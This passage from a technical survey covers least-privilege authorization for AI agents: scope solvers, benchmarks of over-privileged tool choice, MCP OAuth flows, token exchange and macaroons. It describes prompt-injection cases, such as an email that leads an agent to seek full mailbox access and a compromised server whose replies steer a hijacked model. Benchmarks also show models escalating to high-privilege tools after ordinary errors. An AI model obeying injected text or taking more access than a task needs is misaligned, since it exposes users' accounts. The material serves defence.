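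MiniScope minimises the sum of the scopes' sizes, so it counts a method twice when two scopes share it. Suppose that a task needs $m_1$ and $m_2$, and that $s_4$ authorises $\{m_1, p, q\}$, $s_5$ authorises $\{m_2, p, q\}$ and $s_6$ authorises $\{m_1, m_2, p, q, r\}$. The solver returns $s_6$, because its size is 5 and the sizes of $s_4$ and $s_5$ total $3 + 3 = 6$. But $s_4$ and $s_5$ together authorise only four distinct methods, while $s_6$ authorises those four and $r$. Developers could fix this by giving each method a variable $y_m$, requiring $y_m \ge x_s$ whenever $m \in M(s)$, and minimising the sum of the $y_m$. It is unclear how often the problem arises with real scopes.

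The solver also has to accept whatever plan the model produces. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reply to an email about an event. MiniScope first requests read-only access to Gmail. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, and the model adds the deletion to its plan. The smallest grant that covers the new plan is full access to the mailbox, so MiniScope requests that from the user. The attack fails if the user refuses, but it succeeds if the user approves, even though the solver worked correctly. MiniScope also doesn't protect against a harmful call that an approved scope already covers, such as a reply that contains private information.

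### What Zhu and colleagues measured

Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack, Notion and Zoom. They had a model write the user requests. Each tested model received the table of scopes and methods along with the plan's list of calls, and had to return the smallest list of scopes sufficient for those calls.

Three commercial models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) matched the solver in 70–83% of cases. Two open models, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B, matched it in only 20–34%. The commercial models mostly erred by granting too much and seldom left out a scope that the plan needed. GPT-5's grants authorised 3–12% more methods than the solver's on average, depending on the kind of task, while Qwen3-30B's authorised up to 119% more.

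Models made errors most often where the scope hierarchy was deep, as in Google Calendar, and where a task involved several applications. They did much better with Dropbox, which has a flat hierarchy. Misleading names also caused mistakes. For example, Outlook's `Mail.ReadWrite` doesn't authorise everything that `Mail.Read` does, although its name suggests it would.

These error rates depend on how the solver ranks sets of scopes. A model that chose $s_4$ and $s_5$ in the invented case above would count as over-privileged, even though its grant was smaller than the solver's. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but there is still little reason to use a model for this step, because the solver is faster and its result doesn't vary. MiniScope added 1–6% to the time a task took, not counting the time a user spends on approvals. Tasks that involved several applications took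 about 5 seconds on average with MiniScope and about 20 seconds when GPT-5 chose the scopes, which also added roughly six cents per request.

The solver can also audit products that people already use. ChatGPT and Claude offer connectors, which link the assistant to a user's account on another service. Zhu and colleagues took the scopes that each connector requested and compared them with the smallest grant for the actions the connector offered. The table gives the number of methods that each grant allows:

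| Service | ChatGPT requested | ChatGPT needed | Claude requested | Claude needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google file storage | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | – | – |

Six of the nine connectors requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors were described in the product as read-only but could modify and delete emails and events. Claude's storage connector had an optional scope for changing and deleting files, which also went beyond its stated purpose. The figures describe the connectors in late 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic may have changed the requests since. The "needed" columns may also overstate what the connectors need. For example, the narrowest scopes that cover the Gmail connector's actions allow 32 methods, and the connector may use only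 some of them.

### When no grant is smallest

In the first invented case, the solver chose $s_3$ because it permits three operations and the other grant permits four. But $s_3$ permits $y$, which the other grant doesn't. Neither grant's reach contains the other's, so both are minimal by the formal definition. If $y$ deletes the account while $x$ and $z$ read public profiles, most people would rather approve the grant with four operations.

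Xu measured how often this happens in the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. The Google tables cover 517 APIs and 23,852 methods. The Microsoft tables list 919 permissions for Microsoft Graph, the interface to a company's mail, files, calendars and user directory. Xu generated tasks from the structure of the tables. A Google task, for example, consists of all the methods for one type of resource. A program then listed every minimal sufficient grant for each task.

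On Microsoft Graph, 29.8–33.3% of the tasks had two or more minimal grants, depending on whether the program acted for a work account, for a personal account or on its own authority. The 33.3% figure comes from only 24 personal-account tasks, so about 30% is more reliable. On Google, 3.2% of 2,822 tasks had two or more minimal grants. Xu attributes the difference to Google's finer scopes.

Two of the pairs show why a single count can't settle the matter:

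| Task | Minimal grant | Operations | Of which writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read BigQuery project metadata | `bigquery` | 286 | 144 |
| | `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 |
| Manage application registrations | `Application.ReadWrite.All` | 243 | 153 |
| | `AppRegistration.Create` with `Directory.Read.All` | 297 | 20 |

BigQuery is Google's data warehouse. The `bigquery` scope reaches about half as many operations as the read-only scope, and 10 services instead of 27, but it allows more than twice as many writes. A company might choose `bigquery` to limit leaks or the read-only scope to limit damage. Xu counts 61 writes even under the read-only scope. Xu infers writes from the type of web request and tries to exclude harmless ones, but some of the 61 may still not change anything, in which case the difference in writes between the two scopes would be even larger.

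Xu scored the grants on four measures of risk: the number of operations, the number of writes, the number of services reached, and whether the grant reaches any administrative functions. Two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of the Google pairs and for 15.7–23.4% of the Graph pairs in the two main modes. Microsoft publishes its own rating of each permission on a scale from 1 to 4, but the ratings were equal for 67.4% and 74.4% of the pairs in those modes. For instance, a program can list and create OAuth permission grants with one permission that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) or another that reaches 11, and both have the top rating of 4. The ratings were also equal for about 61% of the pairs in which one grant was smaller, so the scale's main problem may be that four levels are too few.

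A service can remove such a conflict by adding a scope. If two grants both cover the task, the operations they share cover it too, and a scope for just those operations would be smaller than either grant. In the first invented case, that scope would authorise only $m_1$ and $m_2$. Adding a scope is realistic where the existing ones are merely too coarse. A scope that cuts across several separate products is harder to justify, and in 28–46% of the pairs, depending on the table, each grant reaches services that the other doesn't.

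The study has a single author, and its percentages describe tasks generated from the tables. Real agents may mostly do a few common tasks, so their users could run into the problem more or less often than in the study. The tables also leave out limits on particular files or mailboxes. Xu argues that such limits could only create more conflicts, which seems right given the example of owned calendars. Both tables are public, so other researchers can repeat the count without running a model.

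### How models choose between grants

Xu also gave six frontier models, each from a different company, a shuffled list of grants for each of 285 Graph tasks. Every grant was sufficient for the task, but some were minimal and others were larger. Xu instructed the models to pick the one that granted the least additional authority. Over 1,708 decisions, the models picked a minimal grant 99.0% of the time, but picked a grant that was smallest on all four risk measures only 66.7% of the time.

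The second figure isn't a simple success rate, because some lists contained no grant that was smallest on every measure. In 22.1% of the decisions, another option was at least as good as the chosen one on all four measures and better on at least one, which is a better sign of poor choices. Almost all of the options chosen in those decisions still counted as minimal. The models would therefore get nearly full marks on a benchmark that checks only for minimality, even though about one in five of their choices was avoidable.

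The models may not have known how much each permission allowed. In a separate test where every option was minimal, the models picked the grant with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time when they saw only the permission names. When Xu added the number of operations next to each name, the share rose to 79.9%. Three of the six models then picked that grant almost every time, and the other three did so in 53–77% of decisions.

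The 99.0% in Xu's test doesn't show that models have improved since Zhu and colleagues found error rates of 17–30% for commercial models, because the tasks differed. In the MiniScope test, a model had to compose a list of scopes from a long table, so it could include too much or omit something necessary, and its answer had to match the cost of the solver's. In Xu's test, every option on a short list was sufficient, and any minimal grant counted as correct. Xu chose this format to isolate the choice between sufficient grants. A deployed agent has to request scopes without such a list, so its task is closer to MiniScope's.

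### Over-privilege in agents and apps

The smallest grant depends on the plan, and the plan depends on which tools the model tends to choose. If a model plans to read a calendar entry with an administrator's tool, the solver will find the smallest grant that includes that tool.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this preference with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offers three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege tools, and any of the six can complete the task. The low-privilege tools sometimes fail temporarily, for example because of a connection error. A model counts as over-privileged if, within five turns, it uses a high-privilege tool before trying all the low-privilege ones.

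Six of the eleven models chose a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%. Errors made this more common. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. An agent may thus treat a temporary network fault as a sign that it needs more authority. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It lowered the rate for one small model from 68.8% to 62.5% and raised it for another from 50.4% to 60.7%.

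Labeling each tool with its privilege level helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models and added each tool's privilege to its description. Over-privileged selection fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, and irrelevant labels in the same format had no such effect. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the switch to high-privilege tools until the low-privilege ones had run out. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better, but even in the best case, a model completed only 51.1% of scenarios without a high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%.

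*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates on another benchmark, which tests how models use skills. A skill is a set of written instructions that tells an agent how to do one kind of task and which tools to use. Ten models first had to choose the narrowest sufficient skill from a list of 20, and failed in 35.5–52.7% of 600 requests. They then had to choose tools while staying within a given skill, and failed in 45.2–66.6% of 1,543 requests. When a broader tool was more convenient because it needed less information from the model, the failure rate for choosing tools rose to 75–98%.

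Claude Sonnet 4.6, which stayed below 10% in ToolPrivBench, failed 40.3% of the skill requests and 56.8% of the tool requests in FORTIS. Differences between the benchmarks could explain the gap. Yang and colleagues removed scenarios from ToolPrivBench if their wording made the high-privilege tools look better. Li and colleagues deliberately included vague requests and convenient broad tools in FORTIS, and didn't tell the models to prefer the least privilege when choosing a skill. When FORTIS requests made the necessary authority clear, only 3.3–16.7% of the skill choices failed. FORTIS also counts any tool outside the reference set as over-privilege, even a read-only one, so its figures for tools probably overstate how much additional authority the models would have used.

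Together, the two benchmarks show that a model's tendency to overreach varies a great deal with the wording of a request and with ordinary errors. Neither measures how often agents overreach in general, and both use tasks built to have a clear lowest-privilege answer. Li and colleagues conclude that something outside the model has to enforce the limits, and a narrow token does that at the service.

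Conventional software has the same problem. Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Permissions*, studied third-party apps for Microsoft 365, which request many of the permissions in Xu's Graph tables. They compared each app's requested permissions with its declared purpose and looked for unusual combinations. Over-privileged access was common, permissions were disclosed inconsistently, and unusual combinations tended to involve riskier permissions. An app may need an unusual permission for a feature that its description leaves out, but an administrator can't easily tell whether it does if the disclosure is incomplete.

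### Consent fatigue

Someone has to approve each grant of scopes, and narrower grants mean more requests. People who see many requests tend to start approving them without reading them, a problem known as consent fatigue. It is especially dangerous with agents because a hijacked model can trigger requests itself.

Products differ in when they ask the user for approval. Claude asks before every call to a custom tool server, according to Zhu and colleagues, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs low-risk actions automatically and asks about risky ones, such as network access. Connectors ask only once, when the user links the account. This is convenient, but it encourages developers to request every scope the connector might ever need at the start.

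MiniScope users approve scopes instead of individual methods, so one approval covers a group of similar calls. Zhu and colleagues had a model write three months of Gmail requests and simulated several kinds of user. Between 18% and 60% of requests led to a confirmation, depending on the user, which is about one to three prompts a day for somebody who makes five requests a day. A simulated user who always chose "always allow" saw prompts only at the beginning, but the agent then kept every scope it had received. When a language model played the user, MiniScope needed about a quarter as many confirmations as a system that requires approval for each method.

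The simulation involved no real people, so it counts prompts but doesn't show whether anyone would read them. In the malicious email example, the protection depends entirely on the user noticing that a reply shouldn't require full access to the mailbox. *MiniScope* acknowledges that users may approve requests that are too broad.

Jia and Peng (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, propose requesting all the scopes for a workflow together. Each tool would publish the scopes it needs. The agent would collect the scopes for all planned steps, drop any that a broader one already includes, and send the user to a single consent page for each authorization server. For example, if a workflow reads a document, updates it and creates a calendar event, the agent would request write access to the drive and to the calendar. It would omit read access to the drive if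 the server defines write access as including read access.

The proposal is an early draft by two Huawei engineers, Jia and Peng, who describe its two main risks. Users may approve a long list of scopes without understanding it. The agent also keeps its permissions from the first step during later steps, and still has all its permissions when it finishes. Jia and Peng recommend grouping the scopes on the consent page by step, exchanging the token for a narrower one after each step, and revoking it at the end. The exchange and revocation reduce the agent's access without needing the user's attention.

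The draft's format also requires an agent to hold all the scopes that a tool lists, so the tool's developer can't specify that either of two scopes would be enough. For the BigQuery task, the developer would have to choose between allowing more writes and allowing wider reading, and the user would never see the alternative. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. That makes sense for an administrator who can set a rule once, such as preferring fewer writes. For a user in the middle of a task, a choice between 286 and 565 operations is more likely to add to the fatigue.

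There are still few measurements of these trade-offs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on how to judge least-privilege systems, and recommends measuring false denials, delays and the burden on users as well as the share of attacks stopped. A system that refuses every request would stop all attacks, and one that asks the user about every request could score just as well if the test assumes that users always answer correctly.

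## Giving each tool its own credential

The 13 pairs that remain in the running example belong to five credentials. The failing test requires only two of them, but the developer will want the others for other work, so it also matters which programs hold them. Suppose the agent reaches the code host, the cloud accounts, the database and the mailbox through four tool servers, while the harness keeps the model-provider key. The developer can hand out the credentials in three ways:

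| Arrangement | Who holds the secrets | What a compromised cloud server gains | What a hijacked model can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared set for the whole agent | The harness and every tool server | 13 pairs | 13 pairs |
| One credential per tool server | Each server holds its own | 6 pairs | 13 pairs |
| One credential per call | An issuer outside the agent, which gives the server a token for each call | 1 pair per call it receives | 13 pairs, unless the issuer refuses a call |

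The counts assume that each server offers tools for everything its credential permits.

Developers often share credentials between tools by accident. A harness that passes all its environment variables to every tool server gives the mail server the cloud key, which it never uses. An attacker who slips malicious code into an update of the mail server then gets access to the cloud accounts as well as the mailbox.

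With one credential per server, the same attacker gets only the two pairs for the mailbox. The cloud server is the worst case, with six. If $H_i$ is the set of credentials on server $i$, the loss from one compromised server falls from $|R(H)| = 13$ to at most

$$\max_i |R(H_i)| = 6.$$

The developer can also revoke the mail token without interrupting work on the code host.

Splitting the credentials doesn't reduce what a hijacked model can do, because the servers still add their credentials to its calls. It does make the tool list a more useful limit, as long as no shell command can read the keys. A hijacked model can't delete a machine through a cloud server that offers only a tool for reading logs, even if the server's key allows deletion.

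Louck and colleagues cite a 2025 design by Narajala and colleagues that goes further, with a registry that issues a token only for the duration of one tool invocation. An attacker who compromises a server then finds no stored key to steal and has to wait for calls to arrive. But the issuer becomes the most valuable target because it can create every credential. It also has to compare each call with the task, because a hijacked model keeps all its access if the issuer grants a token for whatever the model requests.

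Approving every call would exhaust the user. Louck and colleagues suggest a single approval for a series of related payments, such as those for a flight, a hotel and a taxi, with a token that covers only that series.

### How MCP issues a token for each server

*MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) traces how MCP came to separate its tokens. MCP launched without authorization rules. In March 2025, its maintainers adopted OAuth 2.1, a draft that combines OAuth 2.0 with later security advice, and that June they began requiring a separate token audience for each server. The current version dates from 28 July 2026. The maintainers plan to release the next on 30 March 2027, according to their roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

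Authorization remains optional under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). When a remote server supports it, the server takes the role of OAuth's resource server and the harness is the client. The harness may know nothing about the server except its address, so it first has to find out where to log in. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) sets out that part of the process, which covers the first four steps here:

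1. The harness sends the tool server a request without a token.
2. The tool server refuses with status 401. Its reply can include the address of a metadata document and the scopes that the request needs.
3. The harness downloads the document, which lists at least one authorization server. If the reply gave no address, the harness tries standard locations on the tool server.
4. The harness picks an authorization server and downloads that server's own metadata. The document must name the same authorization server that the harness looked up. A document from `attacker.example` that names `honest.example` fails this check.
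5. The harness identifies itself with a client ID. If it has never registered there, it can use the address of a public document that describes it.
6. The user logs in and consents. The harness uses PKCE and names the tool server in the `resource` parameter.
7. The harness attaches the resulting token to every request to that tool server.

For a request to read repository 12, the refusal in step 2 might look like this, with the usual prefix left off the address:

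```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
    resource_metadata="mcp.code.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
    scope="repo12:read"
```

These steps make the harness fetch addresses that a tool server supplies. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious server can supply an address inside the harness's own network. If the harness runs on a cloud machine, that address might belong to the internal service that gives the machine its cloud credentials. Harnesses on servers should therefore block private addresses during discovery.

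Separate tokens also mean more logins, and these may involve several organisations, as Tabata notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026). An attacker may run one of the authorization servers and use a mix-up attack, which tricks the harness into sending the attacker a code that an honest server issued. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the harness sends the verifier along with the code.

To prevent this, the harness must record its chosen authorization server before opening the browser. If the reply contains an `iss` value, the harness compares it with that record before sending the code anywhere. The check can't protect logins at an honest authorization server that omits `iss`, and the current version only recommends including it.

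Many deployed servers fall far short of this standard. Dantuluri and Sundi cite Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, who found that over 40% of 7,973 live remote MCP servers exposed tools without authentication. Some of those servers may offer only public data. But Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

### Why a server must not pass the token on

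The Model Context Protocol (MCP) applies the audience check to tool servers, so a malicious server can't use the harness's token at another one. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that tying tokens to an audience depends on the authorization server supporting it. The harness has to send the `resource` parameter even if the authorization server ignores it.

The tool server also must not forward the harness's token to the service behind it, a practice called token passthrough. Suppose the code host's tool server limits calls per minute. If the code host's API accepted the same token, anyone holding it could call the API directly and avoid the limit. The API's log might also show the tool server's requests as coming from someone else.

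The tool server therefore needs a second credential for the service behind it. This credential determines how much damage a compromised server can do, but the MCP specification doesn't cover how the server uses it, as Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) points out. A server could require narrow, short-lived tokens from every harness and still use one administrator key for all its users' requests. An attacker who compromised that server could do everything the key permits. Checking whether a tool has its own narrow credential requires looking at the connection between the server and the service.

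A shared client ID creates another opening. Some tool servers register once with an outside service and log in all their users under that one registration. After a user has consented once, the service may set a cookie and skip the consent page in future. An attacker can then attack as follows:

1. The attacker registers a new client at the tool server, with a return address that the attacker controls.
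2. The attacker sends the user a login link for that client.
3. The user clicks, and the outside service finds the cookie and shows no consent page.
4. The tool server sends its authorization code to the attacker's address.
5. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and uses the tool server as the user.

To stop this, the tool server must ask the user to approve each new client before it starts the login at the outside service.

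### Asking for more scopes after a refusal

The harness first requests the scopes listed in the server's first refusal. If the refusal lists none, the harness requests every scope listed in the server's metadata. That list should contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but developers sometimes include every scope the server has. A harness that follows the rules then requests full access from the start.

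Later the agent may attempt something its token doesn't cover, such as writing a file with a token for `repo12:read`. The server answers with status 403 and names `repo12:write`. A harness that acts for a user should then do the following:

1. It combines the scopes it requested before with the scopes in the refusal.
2. It sends the user through login and consent for the combined set.
3. It retries the request with the new token, and gives up after a few failures.

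If $S_k$ is the set of scopes after $k$ refusals and $C_{k+1}$ the set named in the next one, then

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \cup C_{k+1}.$$

The set therefore never shrinks under this procedure. Keeping the old scopes prevents the agent from losing access it still needs, and tool servers don't have to track which scopes each client already has. But an agent that needed write access for one minute keeps it for the rest of the token's life. Jia and Peng recommend exchanging the token for a narrower one after the write, which would avoid this, but the procedure doesn't include this step.

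Developers of a tool server also have to decide how many scopes to name when the server refuses a request. Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends adding related scopes that people commonly use together, to save the user another consent page. This is reasonable for two scopes that only allow reading. For an agent exposed to prompt injection, another consent page before the first write is probably worth the interruption, provided the user reads it.

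### Servers on the user's own machine

Many tool servers run on the user's machine as processes that the harness starts and communicates with through standard input and output. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, these servers should take their credentials from the environment instead of following the OAuth procedure. The harness presents no token to the server, so the server has no audience to check and sends no 403 reply that leads to a consent page.

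The separation then depends on how the harness starts each process. It should give the mail server only the mail token and the database server only the database password. Even then, a compromised server may find the other servers' keys in configuration files. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends running each local server in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network. Without a sandbox, four separate keys on a laptop may offer little more protection than a shared set.

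### Trading a token for a narrower one

A remote tool server that can't forward the harness's token still has to act for the user at the service behind it. If one authorization server covers both the tool server and that service, the tool server can use token exchange (RFC 8693). It presents the token it received and requests another with a different audience and fewer scopes.

Suppose the model asks the code host's tool server to read the failing test. The harness's token has the audience `mcp.code.example`, permits reading and writing in repository 12, and lasts an hour. The tool server logs in to the authorization server with its own credential and sends this request, shown without the encoding that a real one needs:

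```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.code.example

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=(the token from the harness)
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&audience=api.code.example
&scope=repo12:read
```

If the authorization server's policy allows the exchange, the new token might decode to this:

```
{
  "iss": "login.code.example",
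  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "api.code.example",
  "scope": "repo12:read",
  "iat": 1791374460,
  "exp": 1791374520,
  "act": {
    "sub": "code-tool-server",
    "act": { "sub": "test-fixer" }
  }
}
```

The new token works only at the code host's API, permits only reading, and expires after a minute. `sub` still identifies the user. `act`, short for actor, identifies the party using the token on the user's behalf, here the tool server. The inner `act` identifies the harness that called the tool server. The code host can log all three and apply stricter rules when a program acts for the user than when the user acts alone. Under RFC 8693, the inner entry is only a record, and access decisions should rely on the user and the current actor.

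If the new token leaks from the API's logs, a thief gets one minute of read access. The exchange helps much less if an attacker controls the tool server, because the server still holds the harness's token and, until that token expires, can exchange it for one with write access. To limit what a compromised tool server can do, the harness has to send it a narrower token.

The standard also doesn't guarantee that the new token is narrower, since that depends on the authorization server's policy. The exchange works only if the authorization server accepts the incoming token. If the code host belongs to another company that doesn't recognise the token, the tool server has to send the user through a separate login.

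### Tokens that any holder can narrow

Token exchange requires a request to the authorization server for each new token. Macaroons and Biscuit are token formats that let a holder narrow a token's permissions without contacting anyone. Dantuluri and Sundi call this attenuation, meaning that any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, but no holder can widen the permissions.

Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014, rely on a function called HMAC. It turns a key and a text into a short signature that nobody can feasibly compute without the key. The service has a secret key $K$ and signs the token's identifier. Each later signature uses the previous one as its key:

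$$\sigma_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, \text{id}), \qquad \sigma_i = \text{HMAC}(\sigma_{i-1}, c_i).$$

Here $c_i$ is the $i$-th caveat. In the running example, the tokens could travel like this:

1. The code host issues a macaroon for reading and writing in repository 12. It contains the identifier and $\sigma_0$.
2. The harness adds the caveat "read only", computes $\sigma_1$, and gives the tool server a copy with $\sigma_1$ in place of $\sigma_0$.
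3. The tool server adds "expires at 12:01", computes $\sigma_2$, and gives a helper program a copy with only $\sigma_2$.
4. The helper sends its copy to the code host, which starts from $K$, recomputes the signatures and compares the last one. It then checks that the request satisfies both caveats.

The helper can read the caveats but can't remove the expiry time, because that would require $\sigma_1$, and nobody can feasibly work back to it from $\sigma_2$. If the original token reaches $R_0$ and caveat $i$ allows the set $C_i$, the narrowed token reaches

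$$R_0 \cap C_1 \cap \dots \cap C_n.$$

Adding a caveat to a macaroon never expands the set of requests it allows. The harness still has the original macaroon, so the caveats protect against a compromised tool server or helper, but not against an attacker who steals the original from the harness.

Checking a macaroon requires $K$, and any service that knows $K$ can also issue new macaroons. Biscuit uses public-key signatures instead, so a service can check a token without being able to issue one. If a service accepts only OAuth tokens, a developer who wants attenuation has to put another program in front of it to check the caveats.

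### What the standards and frameworks leave uncovered

Dantuluri and Sundi list eight requirements for systems in which agents delegate work to one another, and judge how far nine standards meet them. The standards include OpenID Connect, which adds user login to OAuth, and SPIFFE, which gives each running program a cryptographic identity and renews it automatically.

| Requirement | Standards that meet it | Standards that partly meet it |
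|---|---|---|
| Every grant traces back to a person | Token exchange, Macaroons, Biscuit | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Each delegation can only narrow access | Macaroons, Biscuit | OAuth 2.1, token exchange |
| A stolen token doesn't work elsewhere | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP | Macaroons, Biscuit, MCP |
| Credentials expire quickly | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP | Macaroons, Biscuit |
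| Keys rotate automatically | SPIFFE | None |
| Revocation takes effect promptly | None | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE, Macaroons, Biscuit |
| A tamper-evident log links each action to its chain of delegation | None | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, Biscuit, MCP |
| Something other than the model decides what it may do | OAuth 2.1, Macaroons, Biscuit | MCP |

These ratings are Dantuluri and Sundi's reading of the specifications, and some are debatable. In another table in the same paper, they give MCP partial credit for rotation and revocation and none for logging, which contradicts the ratings here. The broader finding doesn't depend on those ratings. No single standard meets all eight requirements, and they found no standard way to combine the standards so that each delegation produces a narrower, short-lived token that only the receiving agent can use.

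Dantuluri and Sundi also examined three frameworks that developers use to build agents: LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. None met any of the eight requirements by default. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, and its out-of-scope tool calls succeeded. They inspected the code of the other two. None of the three claims to be an authorization system, so the result mostly means that developers have to supply the limits themselves.

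To fill the gap, Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a program between the agents and their tools:

1. Each agent proves its identity to the broker.
2. A token represents the access that a person has granted.
3. When an agent delegates part of its task, the broker issues a new token that covers only that part, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent.
4. The broker checks every tool call against the token and logs the chain of delegation.
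5. When someone revokes a token, the broker also refuses the tokens derived from it.

The broker blocked all four attacks that succeeded against an unprotected setup, and 11 attacks on its own design. It also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, but correct signature checks should do that, so the result mainly rules out gross errors in the code. As Dantuluri and Sundi expected, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity.

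One of the attacks the broker blocked was a confused deputy. Like a service that checks scopes, though, the broker can stop such an attack only when the request falls outside what the token allows. On a laptop, a check took about 2.6 microseconds and an exchange 5.4. Running the broker on another machine would add network delay, but the delay would probably still be small compared with the time a model takes to respond. The evaluation used no live model, and Dantuluri and Sundi haven't released the code.

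### Attaching only the tools a task needs

Even if tools are perfectly separated, a hijacked model that is allowed to call every tool can use all of their credentials. In the running example, no tool server holds more than six pairs, but the model can still reach all 13.

The model reads each server's output before it chooses the next call, so a compromised server can return instructions that affect calls to the others, as Dhamsania explains. An attacker who controls only the mail server holds two pairs directly. If the model follows the instructions in that server's replies, the attacker can also use the ten pairs on the other three servers without seeing their credentials. The limit of six therefore applies only to stolen credentials.

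Dhamsania reports that attacks by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 succeeded 78.3% of the time against an agent with five connected servers. The article takes this figure from another security company's blog and gives no comparison with fewer servers, so it doesn't show how much risk each server adds.

The developer can reduce the model's reach by attaching only the tools and credentials that the current task needs. To fix the failing test, the harness starts the code host's server with its token for repository 12 and leaves the other three servers off. The model can then use two pairs through the server, and the harness uses a third to connect to the model. The task and the harness need only these three pairs.

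The choice of which servers to attach has to happen before the model reads any outside text, and the model must not be able to change it alone. If the agent can attach servers at any time, a hijacked model will attach the cloud server first. The user could choose the servers, or the harness could apply a fixed profile for each kind of task.

The saving depends on how often tasks need each tool. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the developer gives the agent 20 tasks. All 20 need the code host, four need the database, two need the cloud accounts and one needs the mailbox. With every server attached throughout, the model has 12 pairs in each task, or 240 in total. With only the necessary servers attached, the total is

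$$20 \times 2 + 4 \times 2 + 2 \times 6 + 1 \times 2 = 62,$$

about a quarter as many. The cost is that the agent sometimes lacks a tool that nobody expected it to need. If the test fails because a database table has changed, the agent has to stop and ask. Frequent interruptions of this kind would encourage users to attach everything again.

An organisation can now give its users access to all their connected MCP servers through one login, as Carleton announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026). This spares users a series of consent pages, but a harness that connects every available server at login also gives the model the widest possible access. The organisation can manage access centrally and still keep tool sets small if the harness attaches only some of the servers on the organisation's list.

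A company can also enforce the choice at a gateway, a program that all tool calls pass through. The July 2026 version of MCP provides headers that name the method and the tool, so a gateway can authorize each call before it reaches the server, according to @IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*. Blocking the cloud tools at the gateway limits what a hijacked model can do, but a compromised cloud server still holds its key, so withholding the credential protects against more.

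Some tasks need every tool. The harness can divide such a task among sub-agents and give each one only the tools for its part, so that a sub-agent reading mail cannot access the cloud accounts. This limits what each model that handles outside text can do. But the sub-agent's report can still contain an attacker's instructions, and the main agent may follow them with whatever tools it has kept.

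## Limits that scopes cannot express: arguments, amounts and data flows

In the running example, no scope for repository 12 can allow a correct fix but block a backdoor. The problem is easier to see with payments. Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer 100 dollars to Bob, and the bank offers a scope called `transfer`. Sharma and colleagues call the transfer function the operator, and the function together with its arguments (here the amount and the recipient) the operation. The scope covers only the operator, so a hijacked agent whose token has this scope can send 5,000 dollars to a stranger.

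The bank could offer finer scopes, such as one for transfers of up to 500 dollars to one recipient. But for a customer with 50 saved recipients and 20 possible limits, the bank would need $50 \times 20 = 1{,}000$ scopes. An agent with the 500-dollar scope could also still pay 500 dollars when told to pay a 430-dollar bill.

### Putting the amount into the request

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), define a parameter called `authorization_details`, which a client can send instead of a scope or along with one. For the transfer to Bob, it might contain this:

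```
[
  {
    "type": "transfer",
    "locations": ["api.bank.example"],
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "amount": { "currency": "USD", "value": "100.00" },
    "recipient": "account-5521"
  }
]
```

The authorization server shows the user the amount and the recipient. If the user approves, the server attaches the same details to the token, and the bank refuses a transfer that doesn't match them.

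Some fields, such as `actions`, are common to many services, and an object asks for every combination of the values it lists in them. One object that lists reading and writing as actions, and contacts and photos as data, asks for four permissions. An agent that only needs to read contacts and write photos should send two separate objects, one for each permission.

The designer of each API decides what the other fields mean. The sample above sets an amount but doesn't limit the number of transfers. Unless the bank defines this type of permission as single-use, an agent could pay Bob 100 dollars repeatedly until the token expires.

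The format also can't express a value that nobody knows yet. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance from a bank account. When the user approves the task, the agent hasn't read the balance. It could read the balance first and then request a token for the exact amount, but the user would have to approve another request for every such step. Sharma and colleagues argue that this amounts to confirming each call, which users soon do without looking. A hijacked agent could also put the attacker's account number into the request, and a user who approves it without looking could authorize the payment.

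### Checking a call against the task

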